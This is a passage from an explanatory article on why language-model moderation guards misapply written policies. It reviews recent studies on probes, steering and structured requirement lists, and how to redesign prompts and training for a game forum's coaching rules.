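Newer models show a smaller gap. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 2,005 questions about treatment decisions for cancer patients. Models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but didn't give a fully correct final answer in 3.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to 9.1% (Qwen 3.6-Plus) of cases. The models got most of the questions wrong, so these cases make up only about 4% of Gemini's failures and 13% of Qwen's.

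Even those shares may be too high. A program checked whether the reasoning contained the correct step, so a model that listed three treatments could get credit for knowing the right one. Zhang and colleagues say that models often listed several acceptable treatments and then asked for more information. They treat this as a failure to commit, but elsewhere they say that questions of this type require the model to ask for more information before acting. Two oncologists agreed with 93% of the program's judgments of final answers, but they did not check whether the reasoning showed knowledge of the right step.

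### Getting one question right and the next one wrong

Another approach is to ask for the intermediate conclusion and the decision in separate prompts. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, used a game with two options, one of which earns a point. A source reports each result. After round four, the winning option may switch, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both may happen. The prompt also contains an independent record of the true result of one later round. If the source's report of that round differs from the record, the source is lying.

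In one prompt, the model had to say whether the source was honest. In the other, it was given the same history and had to choose between two new options, with only the source's reports about them. If the source is lying, the right choice is the option the source reported as losing.

The table covers the situation where the payouts swapped and the source also began to lie, so that the two changes cancelled out and the reports looked normal:

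| Model | Said "lying" without the record | Said "lying" with the record | Chose the right new option after saying "lying" with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.5% | 93.8% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.8% | 100% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.6% | 99.6% | 43.9% |

The first two columns show that the models used the record. This is harder to establish when the reports visibly reversed, because Qwen2.5-72B then said "lying" every time, even without the record. The last column shows that the models usually followed a source they had correctly identified as a liar.

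However, the models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. In the second prompt, a model had to identify the liar and reverse its report in one step, so it may never have identified the liar there. When Nik Khah stated in the prompt what had happened, the models chose correctly about 99% of the time. They could use the conclusion when they had it in writing, but mostly failed when they had to both reach it and use it. So a correct answer to "Is Varga's match in progress?" doesn't show an operator that the guard uses this fact when it judges post C.

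A direct question can also produce the right answer for the wrong reason. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) reports that four older models noticed 75% to 95% of faulty science questions when the prompt asked whether there was an issue, but only 10% to 35% when it just told them to answer. All 1,000 test questions were faulty, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Nik Khah's experiment did include honest sources, and Qwen2.5-72B wrongly called 38% of them liars even when nothing had changed. An operator who asks a guard "Does this post break rule 1?" should ask about harmless posts too.

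### Probes and AUROC

Right answers may also exist inside a model without appearing in its text. Researchers look for them with probes, the simple classifiers that they train on a model's activations (the numbers each layer produces for every token). A probe might predict whether a post names a ranked player, for example, and it usually has this form:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training the probe doesn't change the model. Researchers then test the probe on examples it wasn't trained on.

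Researchers often report the result as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

Suppose a probe gives three rule-breaking posts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three permitted posts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a rule-breaking post with a permitted one, and the rule-breaking post scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. To make decisions, the probe also needs a threshold:

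| Threshold | Rule-breaking posts caught | Permitted posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The AUROC is 0.89 in every row because it depends only on the order of the scores. The same probe would detect nothing at a threshold of 0.95.

### A probe that found hazards the model missed

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 short patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B. Of these, 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's answers caught 65 of the hazards, or 45.1%, and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe on the model's activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

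Basu and colleagues calculate a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does by subtracting 45.1% from 98.2%, but these figures measure different things. The 98.2% describes how well the probe ranks cases across all thresholds, while the 45.1% is the share of hazards the model caught at a single threshold. A fair comparison would set the probe's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless cases, as the model did, and then compare the share of hazards each caught.

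The paper doesn't make this comparison, but its reported probe accuracy of 96.25% means 15 errors in 400 cases. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, the probe caught 129 of 144, or 90%. It wrongly flagged at most 15 harmless cases, or 6% of them. Lowering its threshold to allow as many false alarms as the model made could not reduce the number of hazards it caught. With equal false alarms, then, the probe would catch at least 90% of hazards, while the model's answers catch 45%.

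Part of that difference comes from how the researchers scored the answers. Their program looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". An improved version found that the model had caught 72.9% of the hazards, which leaves a gap of at least 17 points.

The probe flagged at least 24 of the hazards the model missed, since the improved program still counted 39 missed hazards and the probe missed at most 15. This matters because a probe could be accurate overall but fail on exactly the cases the model gets wrong, and it would then give no sign that the model held the right answer.

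It is less clear that the probe detected a conclusion the model had reached. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe did better, so it must have used more than the source. But a probe at the earliest layer, before the model had done much with the text, already had an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 95.5%. The wording alone seems almost enough to separate the cases. Qwen's activations may therefore have contained the information needed to identify a hazard without representing the conclusion that there was one.

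### Attempts to correct the model from inside

If the right answer is in the activations, it might be possible to push the model towards giving it. The usual method is steering, which adds a chosen direction v to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength. Basu and colleagues tried this method and several related ones. The first two rows below come from another model, Steerling-8B, which routes its processing through thousands of named concepts that the researchers can switch on or off.

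| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off concepts linked to hazards | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Fix 20 hazard-related features at high values | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steer at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steer at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Switching off the relevant concepts worked no better than switching off random ones. The last two rows are more promising. The paper counts them as separate methods, but they are practically the same, because in both, v was the difference between the average activations for caught and missed hazards. A random direction of strength 5 corrected 3 hazards and lost 9, so the choice of direction mattered.

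But the researchers calculated v from the same hazards on which they tested it, which probably makes the result look better than it should. Their comparison also includes only hazards, so steering that made the model call every patient an emergency would look perfect in this table. An operator steering a guard would have to check how many permitted posts the steering caused it to flag.

### Why detecting something may not change the verdict

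A direction that separates two kinds of case perfectly can have no effect on the answer. In the last step of processing, the model scores each possible next word by multiplying the final activations h by that word's own list of weights, u. For a guard that answers "flag" or "allow":

log-odds of "flag" over "allow" = (u_flag − u_allow) · h

Adding αv to these final activations changes the log-odds by α(u_flag − u_allow) · v. If v is at right angles to u_flag − u_allow, the change is zero, however strong the steering. If h had only two numbers, for example, the first could encode whether a post names a ranked player, while the second alone determined the verdict. A probe could then read the first number perfectly, but changing it would not affect the verdict. Steering at an earlier layer has less predictable effects because the later layers process the change.

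Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar separation in Gemma 2-2B, a very small model. They asked it about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly distinguished invented names from real ones, but the model still made up an answer about 70% of the time.

The researchers compared a direction that detected invented names with one that made the model decline to answer. The cosine between them was 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Removing the detection direction from the activations had almost no effect on the model's next word. Adding a different detection direction, calculated from the activations, made the model invent answers more often.

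This is some evidence that the model wasn't using the information the probe found. It isn't conclusive, because the two detection directions were almost at right angles. Removing one would leave the information in the other, where the model could still use it.

The small cosine doesn't explain the behaviour by itself either. Llama 3.2 1B had a similar cosine, 0.20, but declined to answer every question about an invented name. Galeone and colleagues could also completely control whether Gemma puts code marks around its output. They measured the angle for this behaviour in the same way, using a detection direction calculated from activations, and it was again close to a right angle. They conclude that the angle can't predict whether steering will work.

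They then rotated the detection direction by 15° towards the one for declining and steered the model with it. On a harder set of questions, the model declined 73% of those with obviously invented names, up from 40%, and 60% of those with subtler ones, up from 13%. It gave only one extra wrong response to 55 real questions. But the rotation may have contributed little to these gains. In an earlier trial with 20 invented names, steering at every angle from 0° to 90° made the model decline between 80% and 90% of the time. The harder test compared the 15° version only with no steering.

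### Information the model never uses

The main objection to using a probe as evidence that the model holds the right answer is that the probe may compute the answer itself. Activations contain a great deal of information about the prompt, and a classifier with thousands of weights can learn to extract information the model doesn't use in producing its answer.

One reply is to run a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, for example after assigning each player's name at random to group 1 or group 2. If the probe predicts these groups as well as it predicts the real labels, its success reflects the probe's own ability to learn more than the information the model holds. Even if the probe does much worse on the arbitrary labels, the model may not use the information the probe found.

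In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) ran a related check by giving small models multi-step arithmetic problems in which an earlier answer had been replaced with a wrong one. Probes detected the wrong answers with an AUROC above 0.98. To test whether the probes recognized only particular kinds of error, such as a number ten times too large, the researchers trained them on four kinds and tested them on a fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 whichever kind was left out of training.

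The probe's score didn't predict whether the planted error would lead to a wrong final answer, though (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53). The signal was evidently about as strong when the model recovered from the error as when it didn't. These estimates are rough. The reported percentages fit a test of only 86 problems, and the models solved at most 31% of them without a planted error, so no more than about 27 wrong answers could count as caused by the error.

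The second reply is to use a causal intervention, changing the information to see whether the answer changes. Goel and colleagues had the models redo the step that contained the planted error. The probe then flagged an error in only 32% to 39% of cases, down from at least 96%, but the final answers didn't improve. They take this as evidence that what the probe detected was not the immediate cause of the wrong answers, and say their results don't establish what the models use. Even this evidence is hard to interpret because the models are weak at arithmetic, and a model that can't solve the problem will fail with or without the planted error.

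A successful intervention is stronger evidence than a failed one. When Galeone and colleagues added their formatting direction, the code marks disappeared every time, and none of 100 random directions had this effect. An intervention may fail because the model doesn't use the information, or because a later layer has another copy of it.

### From facts to policies

Most of this evidence concerns facts, calculations and clinical judgement, where the right answer, such as whether two drugs interact dangerously, doesn't depend on a rule in the prompt. But whether post C breaks the forum's policy depends on both the post and the policy, and a model could represent each accurately without combining them. The experiments make it plausible that a guard holds a correct verdict it doesn't give, but they don't show how often this happens or whether it explains the errors on unfamiliar rules.

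A probe tested under supplied rules can also score well without using the rules. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, which audits both probes and guards, reports that the guard LPG kept more than half of its "unsafe" verdicts after researchers deleted the violated rule. The rate was the same when they removed the whole policy, with LPG still classifying 101 of 182 cases as unsafe. If a guard's verdicts depend so heavily on the content, a probe could predict them well without any information about the rules.

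### Looking for a hidden verdict on the forum

To rule this out, the forum can build a test in which neither the post nor the policy gives the answer on its own. The test needs two versions of rule 3, one about naming ranked players and one about naming unranked players, and a list of ranked players in the prompt. None of the posts gives advice, and all concern league matches in progress.

| Post | Rule 3 covers ranked players | Rule 3 covers unranked players |
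|---|---|---|
| Names a ranked player | Flag | Allow |
| Names an unranked player | Allow | Flag |

With equal numbers of posts in each cell, a probe that used only the post or only the policy would have an AUROC of 0.5. Adding the two kinds of information together would do no better, because each player type and each version of the rule leads to "flag" exactly half the time. A simple probe can succeed only if the model has already combined them. The operator should train the probe on some players and wordings, test it on others, and measure its accuracy separately on the posts the guard got wrong. If the probe is right about most of those, with no more false alarms than the guard, the guard probably had the right verdict internally but didn't output it.

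This requires access to the model's activations, which companies generally don't provide for their commercial models. An operator without it can still ask the guard about each step in a separate prompt, such as whether the player is ranked and whether rule 3 makes the post live coaching. The operator can then ask for the verdict twice, once with only the policy and the post, and once with the correct answers to those questions added. If the guard answers the separate questions correctly but gives the right verdict only when the prompt includes the answers, it can do each step but doesn't reliably connect them. If the verdict is still wrong with the answers included, the guard is failing at the last step, and a learned default becomes a more likely cause.

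## Change the prompt

Once an operator has some idea why a guard misapplies a rule, the prompt is usually the cheapest thing to change. The model stays as it is, and the operator can undo the change in minutes. Different causes call for different changes:

| Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|
| The model overlooks a requirement | Have it list the requirements before it decides |
| It gets each step right but doesn't connect them | Ask about each step and let software combine the answers |
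| The rule is vague, or moderators follow an unwritten convention | Rewrite the rule, or add past decisions as examples |
| A learned default or an everyday meaning wins | Define or rename the term, and spell out the cases where the default goes wrong |

The evidence is most limited for learned defaults, because few of the experiments on prompts separate rules that oppose a model's habits from rules that are merely new. Raising the reasoning effort is also easy to try, and it helped GPT-5.5 on the harder levels of SafePyramid.

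### List the requirements first

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines why models fail on CL-bench, where each task depends on new rules and facts in the prompt. GPT-5.1 met 76.0% of the grading criteria but passed only 22.6% of the tasks, because a model fails a task if it misses even one criterion.

The researchers overstate how close most of these failures came to passing when they call them near misses. Of the tasks GPT-5.1 failed, it missed exactly one criterion in 281, or about 19%. Their overall figures imply an average of about five missed criteria per failed task, out of roughly 17.

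They also sorted the criteria into two main kinds. Content criteria concern what the answer says, such as which event in a log is abnormal, while specification criteria concern local requirements, such as marking a skipped event number with the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning". In the 281 tasks, 75.3% of the missed criteria were specifications. But GPT-5.1 met specifications slightly more often than content criteria overall (76.7% against 73.4%). Specifications make up most of the missed criteria in the near misses at least partly because there are more than twice as many of them as content criteria.

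The user's question hinted at only 23.3% of the specifications, although 95.5% were traceable to the question or the documents that came with it. A model that organises its answer around the question can therefore miss them. Zhong and colleagues tried to prevent this with four steps:

1. **Induce.** The model lists what a valid answer must do, including formats, edge cases and exclusions, and notes the basis for each item. It doesn't answer yet.
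2. **Generate.** It answers with the list in its prompt. If the list and the documents conflict, the documents win.
3. **Check.** In a separate call, the model tests the draft against each item and has to quote the words that satisfy it.
4. **Repair.** It makes small edits to fix the failures.

The full method raised GPT-5.1 from 22.6% to 28.1% of tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B gained 6.2 and 5.3 points. Variations on GPT-5.1 show which steps mattered:

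| Version | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 22.6% |
| List, then answer | 26.1% |
| Answer, check and repair, with no list | 24.3% |
| Answer first, then list, check and repair | 23.7% |
| All four steps, with a generic list | 24.0% |
| All four steps, with another task's list | 22.0% |
| Majority vote over several answers | 24.1% |
| All four steps | 28.1% |

The list alone produced nearly two thirds of the gain, but it had to match the task and come before the answer. Without the check and repair, using a list from another task lowered the score to 19.8%. An operator who revises a policy but leaves an old checklist in the prompt could do similar harm.

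Part of the gain may be specific to the benchmark. The model saw ten examples of grading criteria from other tasks, which taught it what such criteria look like. Without those examples, the model reached 26.7% with the four steps.

Zhong and colleagues also tried twelve existing methods, including retrieving relevant passages, reorganising the documents, self-criticism and checklists that the model writes for itself. These scored between 19.0% and 23.3%, so none clearly beat a direct answer. All twelve scores are multiples of 1/300, which suggests a sample of 300 tasks, although the paper describes full runs of 1,899. With 300 tasks the standard error is about 2.4 points, so a method that added two or three points could have appeared to make no difference.

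### Why most tasks still fail

Even with all four steps, GPT-5.1 failed 72% of the tasks. The lists fully covered 62.5% of the specifications in the hidden grading criteria and partly covered another 31.9%. An item such as "log all sequence gaps" counts as partial coverage because it omits the exact flag, and an answer that follows it would still fail.

This matters for what to fix next. According to Zhong and colleagues, the list had covered 83% of the criteria that the answers still missed, so they see carrying out the requirements as the main remaining problem. Their pass rates allow a finer split, for content and specifications together:

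| Coverage by the list | Share of criteria | Failed by the answer | Share of remaining misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60.8% | 11.2% | 37% |
| Partial | 33.4% | 24.8% | 46% |
| None, or contradicted | 5.8% | 53% | 17% |

More than half of the misses attributed to execution therefore involve an incomplete list item. A more exact list might prevent some of them. Only the 37% are clear cases of a model stating a requirement and then not meeting it.

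Generating the list and then the answer took 54.9 seconds per task, compared with 44.6 for a direct answer, but the model generated three times as many tokens. All four steps took 132.2 seconds and nearly five times as many tokens. The operator of a guard can generate the list once, have a person correct it, and reuse it for every post until the policy changes.

### Give the list a fixed structure

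In *Compile, Don't Memorize*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter kind of list on the same benchmark. A model converts the documents into a form with fixed fields, including what the answer must do, what it must do under certain conditions, what it must not do, and which terms it must reproduce exactly. The model also writes short programs to check the simpler requirements. It then answers with the form in its prompt and corrects the answer if the programs find two or more violations.

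| Model | Direct answer | With the form and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.4% | 21.4% |
| GLM-5 | 16.1% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 11.9% | 12.4% |

The gain for Qwen3-Next-80B, the smallest model, could easily be chance. For Kimi K2.5, removing the form from the answering prompt lowered its score by 3.1 points, while removing the correction step lowered it by 1.3. As in the other study, the list helped more than the checking.

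The form raised every model's score by 20 to 27 points on legal and regulatory tasks, which are the closest to a guard's work. That is encouraging, though it rests on 92 tasks. On open-ended tasks about discovery and simulation, all four models did worse with the form. Qi and colleagues suggest that it made answers tidy but narrow. Forcing a policy that asks for broad judgement into yes-or-no fields may cause the same problem.

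On Kimi K2.5, the method used about 2.85 times as many tokens as a direct answer and took 1.6 times as long. Each document served about five tasks on average. A guard applies one policy to thousands of posts, so preparing the form adds almost nothing per post, but the longer prompt and the corrections would still bring token use to about 2.3 times that of a direct answer.

### Let software combine the answers

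Even with a good form, the model has to work out how the rules interact. Asking about one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions attached, greatly improved results at the middle level of SafePyramid. An operator can also use ordinary code to combine the answers.

The code has to represent the policy's logic, and a plain checklist often can't. *Think Before You Act* (2026) gives the example of an airline that allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds. A checklist that required all four would turn away passengers who qualify. The paper instead has a model write an expression for each decision, using "and", "or" and "not". When the policy is applied, another model answers the separate questions and a program evaluates the expression.

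Turning rules into code should also help with learned defaults, since code has none. *Trace2Policy* (2026) reports scores of 77% to 80% on three sets of real cases using rules turned entirely into code, with no calls to a language model. But this works only if the facts are in a form code can read. If a model has to decide whether a post gives advice, for example, its default can still affect the answer.

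Translating the policy into code can also go badly wrong. In *NOMOS* (2026), a model extracted rules for software agents from written policies. Without further checks, 8 of its 14 airline rules and 3 of its 5 retail rules could never work. One retail rule blocked every conversation. *NOMOS* caught such rules with automatic checks, which looked, for example, for a blocked action that an agent could unlock only by taking that same action. With a policy as short as the forum's, someone can simply test the code on a few posts with known answers.

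### Add examples or past decisions

Examples can convey where moderators draw a line when the written rule leaves it unclear. Majumdar and colleagues compared them with written policy on their Bluesky posts. One prompt contained the full policy. Another had short label definitions, ten typical moderated posts for each kind of violation and ten safe posts. These are the results on the randomly chosen posts:

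| Model | Full policy: precision / recall / F1 | Examples: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 / 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.67 / 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 / 0.67 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.92 / 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 / 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.88 / 0.42 |

The sample contains so few violations that the small differences in F1 mean little. Recall changed more. Examples made Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 catch more violations but also flag more harmless posts, perhaps because Bluesky had moderated about nine in ten of the example posts. Choosing the moderated posts most similar to the one under review made the over-flagging worse.

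The examples were also imperfect. They came from Bluesky's own decisions, and the researchers judged about one in six of the moderated posts in their test to be safe. An operator should review old decisions before using them as examples.

Examples also make labelling slower and more expensive. Gemma 4 handled about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and about 10 with examples. With examples, labelling the whole test set cost 2.7 times as much for Gemini and 32 times as much for GPT-5.6. Many of the examples contained images, so a forum that handles only text would pay less. A better prompt may not be enough for a guard model like Llama Guard 4, which did poorly even with the full policy.

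### What past decisions add to written rules

Majumdar and colleagues compared rules with examples but didn't combine them. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) combined them in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, using two fast models, Jev and Laya. Such models read ordinary text but return a choice, a probability or a score instead of text. For each post, the researchers retrieved the five most similar past decisions.

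The table gives Jev's accuracy and, in brackets, the share of violations for which it named the right rule. PluRule is a set of Reddit comments, half of which break a community rule. HateModerate, the other set, covers hate speech.

| Test set | All written rules | All rules and past decisions | Past decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six large communities | 52.7% (37.1%) | 65.1% (62.3%) | 72.5% (63.9%) |
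| PluRule, official test set | 48.4% (35.3%) | 53.6% (43.9%) | 58.3% (26.5%) |
| HateModerate | 29.4% (27.6%) | 51.6% (54.3%) | 50.9% (44.1%) |

Past decisions don't help every model, even when the possible answers stay the same. Adding them to the full set of rules raised Jev's accuracy on the three tests by 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points. Laya's accuracy fell 1.4 points on the large communities, rose 1.4 on the official PluRule test and rose about 9 on HateModerate, where it still got only 15.5% right.

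The last column is easy to misread because, with only past decisions in the prompt, Jev could choose only "no rules broken" or a rule that one of the five retrieved posts had broken. If none of those posts had broken a rule, "no rules broken" was the only possible answer. On the official PluRule test, this restriction helped raise accuracy to 58.3%, compared with 50% for always answering "no rules broken", but Jev named the right rule for barely a quarter of the violations.

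When Mazzoni and Failla replaced the HateModerate policy names in the past decisions with arbitrary codes, Jev scored 52.5%, slightly more than with the real names and about the same as with the full written policy and past decisions together. Jev could evidently reach most of that score by matching similar cases, without the written rule. That works while the policy stays the same, but if the forum reversed rule 3, old decisions in the prompt would bias the guard towards the old rule.

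*Case as Judge* treats past decisions as the policy. Its system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library, and those that are similar enough vote on the decision. Posts with no close match go to a person. Moderators change the policy by relabeling cases. However, the library held 40,000 cases, and a forum with a new rule has none. For an unfamiliar rule, it is more realistic to invent a few examples of posts that break the rule and posts that don't, and moderators can check every one.

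### Rewrite the policy

Much of the advice on wording comes from practitioners. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) based *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* on their experience leading safety teams at OpenAI and Meta, and on their own trials with models of the time. They recommend headings and lists, a separate definition for each important term, and narrow categories. They also recommend putting the most common or most important categories first, and stating what each category excludes before what it includes.

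They give no measurements, so this is informed opinion, and newer models may care less about formatting. They also admit that the resulting policies are laborious to maintain and hard for people to read. Their own sample policy shows the danger, because its list of what counts as "hate crime text" ends with an item that doesn't count and belongs in the list of exclusions above it.

OpenAI also has a product to promote, and its advice emphasizes definitions. When it released its teen safety policies, it warned that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad goals into precise rules. The policy checks behind SafePyramid are a practical test of precision. Zhang and colleagues rejected words such as "reasonable" and "excessive", and required every exception to name the rule it lifts and state what applies instead.

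A longer policy can help if the extra text settles real cases, as it did for the Bluesky posts. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), a system that researched and expanded short policies raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 on one small model and from 0.810 to 0.831 on another. The gains were largest for subjective categories such as harassment. But each added rule also gives the model another chance to make a mistake. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model received several policies at once and labelled only 46.3% of items correctly under all of them.

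The obvious way to improve a policy is to collect the guard's errors and write a rule for each, but this often breaks decisions that were right. Suppose the forum's guard wrongly flags "Thanks for the tips yesterday!" and the operator adds "Posts that thank someone are allowed." The guard may then allow "Thanks, now hold the bridge!" during a league match. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, express the trade-off as follows:

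change in accuracy = (errors fixed − correct decisions broken) / number of cases

One system leaves the official policy unchanged and adds a short list of clarifications, which a model drafts using 240 to 480 labelled examples. Each section lists exceptions before violations, and every clarification states when it doesn't apply. The guard model cites the clarification it used, so the system can count how many errors each one fixes and causes, then keep, revise or delete it. On three test sets, macro-F1 rose by 4.2 to 11.1 points.

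Two of those sets concern offensive or hateful language, where labels partly reflect the annotators' habits. Some of the gain probably came from learning their unwritten conventions, which is useful if the operator agrees with them. A person should therefore read each clarification before it becomes part of the forum's rules.

### A new prompt for the forum

For the game forum, the most promising changes are a list of requirements, a clearer policy and some help from software. The operator can have a model draft the list from the three original rules and ask the moderators to correct it. The finished list might look like this:

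| Requirement | Error it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Treat advice about an unfinished match as live coaching | Allowing friendly tips |
| Treat naming a ranked player in mid-match as live coaching, even without advice | Allowing post C |
| Report such a post under rule 1 | Citing rule 3, which is only a definition |
| For practice matches, apply rule 2 and not rule 1 | Telling the author of post A to stop helping |
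| Require the tag [P] for live coaching about a practice match | Allowing post A |
| Ignore the tag in any other match | Treating the tag as a permit |
| Don't flag a post just for being rude | Flagging post B |

The moderators also have to settle whether complaints such as "Why is nobody defending the bridge?" count as advice. Suppose they decide to allow them. The new prompt could then read:

> Decide whether the post breaks rule 1, rule 2, both or neither. If it concerns more than one match, judge each match separately.
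>
> A post contains **live coaching** about a match if at least one of these is true:
>
> - It gives advice about the match, and the match has not finished. Advice tells a player what to do, so a complaint that does not do this is not advice.
> - It names a ranked player whose match is in progress, even if it gives no advice.
>
> **Rule 2: practice matches. Check this first.** Live coaching about a practice match breaks rule 2 unless the post has the tag [P]. Do not apply this rule to any other kind of match, even if the post has the tag.
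>
> **Rule 1: all other matches.** Live coaching breaks rule 1.
>
> There are no other rules. Do not flag a post just because it is rude, and do not allow one just because it is friendly.

Rule 3 has moved into the definition, so the guard can no longer cite it. If tests show that the everyday meaning of "coaching" still misleads the guard, the operator can use an invented term in this prompt and keep "live coaching" in the version that members read. Someone then has to keep the two versions consistent.

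This prompt still needs only one model call per post, and the longer text adds little to the cost. If the guard keeps failing to connect the rules, the operator can replace the overall verdict with four questions about each match:

| Question | Post A | Post B | Post C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1. Does the post give advice about the match before it has finished? | Yes | No | No |
| Q2. Does it name a ranked player whose match is in progress? | No | No | Yes |
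| Q3. Is it a practice match? | Yes | No | No |
| Q4. Does the post have the tag [P]? | No | No | No |
| Verdict | Breaks rule 2 | Breaks nothing | Breaks rule 1 |

The software works out the verdict from the answers:

live coaching = Q1 or Q2

breaks rule 1 = live coaching and not Q3

breaks rule 2 = live coaching and Q3 and not Q4

A text search can answer Q4, and the forum's match records can answer Q3 and most of Q2. Only the question about advice really needs a language model. Using the model for less removes several chances for error and leaves less room for its default about friendly or rude posts. It also creates new ways to fail, because the records may lag behind a match that has just ended, a search for "Varga" will miss a nickname, and a post about two matches needs two sets of answers.

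A larger forum might not want to run a model on every post. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs slower reasoning about a policy, but that reasoning has still used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. The forum could skip the model for posts that its records link only to finished matches, as long as it still searches those posts for ranked players who are now in another match.

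### Test the new prompt on fresh posts

An operator who keeps editing a prompt until it handles a set of posts may end up with a prompt that works only on those posts. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a way to avoid this in a guard for coding agents. The operator writes the policy using one set of examples and revises it using the errors on a second set. The operator stops editing when two rounds in a row improve the result by less than 1%, then tests the final policy once on examples not used to write or revise it.

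When it revises the prompt, the forum should count fixes and new errors separately. If a new prompt corrects 18 of 200 verdicts and makes 6 correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by 6 points. The forum should still examine the 6 new errors closely, because they may all involve the same rule.

The flip pairs from the earlier tests are also worth running again. The sentence about friendly posts, for example, might make the guard flag friendly posts in general. It would then correctly flag "Good luck to Okafor, whose semi-final has just started!" under the original policy, but wrongly flag it under a version that allows members to name ranked players.

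## Train a model to apply policies it has not seen

If a guard keeps misapplying a rule however the operator words the prompt, the operator can train the guard. Training it on correctly labeled posts with the same policy in every prompt may not teach it to use the policy, because it can learn the labels from the posts alone.

Suppose the forum trains a guard on 10,000 posts, all labeled under its original three rules. The guard can learn from the posts and labels alone that posts naming a ranked player mid-match are labeled "flag". Training therefore rewards a guard that ignores the policy as much as one that reads it, and their answers differ only when the forum changes rule 3.

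Information theory offers a measure of how much the policy helps in predicting the label:

I(Y; P | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, P)

X is the post, P the policy and Y the correct label. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, given only the post, and H(Y | X, P) is the uncertainty given both the post and the policy. With a single policy the two are equal, so reading the policy gains nothing. If every post appears equally often under a policy that forbids it and one that allows it, the label is equally likely to be either without the policy and certain with it, so the difference is one bit. A few of these flip pairs do little to train a guard to use the policy. If they make up a tenth of the training examples, a guard that ignores the policy can still get 95% of the labels right.

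Shuffling or rewording the rules doesn't help a guard model with its verdict, because the label stays the same. It helps only if the model also has to give the number of the broken rule.

### Guards that fit one policy

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both had policy definitions in their training prompts. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, compared five such guards with the general models their developers had started from. One test set, Aegis 2.0, uses a common list of harms that the researchers treat as familiar to the guards. The other, FinancialRisk, has 2,333 requests and rules for financial services, such as a ban on disclosing confidential information. The table gives F1 for flagging violations:

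| Guard | Aegis: guard / general model | FinancialRisk: guard / general model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.65 / 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.80 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.81 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.54 |

The first three guards lost 12 to 19 points on FinancialRisk, while three of the general models lost only one to four and one gained three. The guards' lower scores are therefore probably not just a sign that FinancialRisk is harder. Liu and colleagues conclude that the guards overfitted to their training policies and "consistently" do worse than general models on new ones, although the smallest guard is an exception.

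Overfitting may explain only part of the gap. The guards did worse mostly because they missed violations. ShieldGemma 2B, for example, had almost no false positives on FinancialRisk but caught only 48% of the violations, so a lower threshold might have narrowed the gap. Four of the five guards also identified the violated category at least as well as their general models did.

### Changing the policy during training

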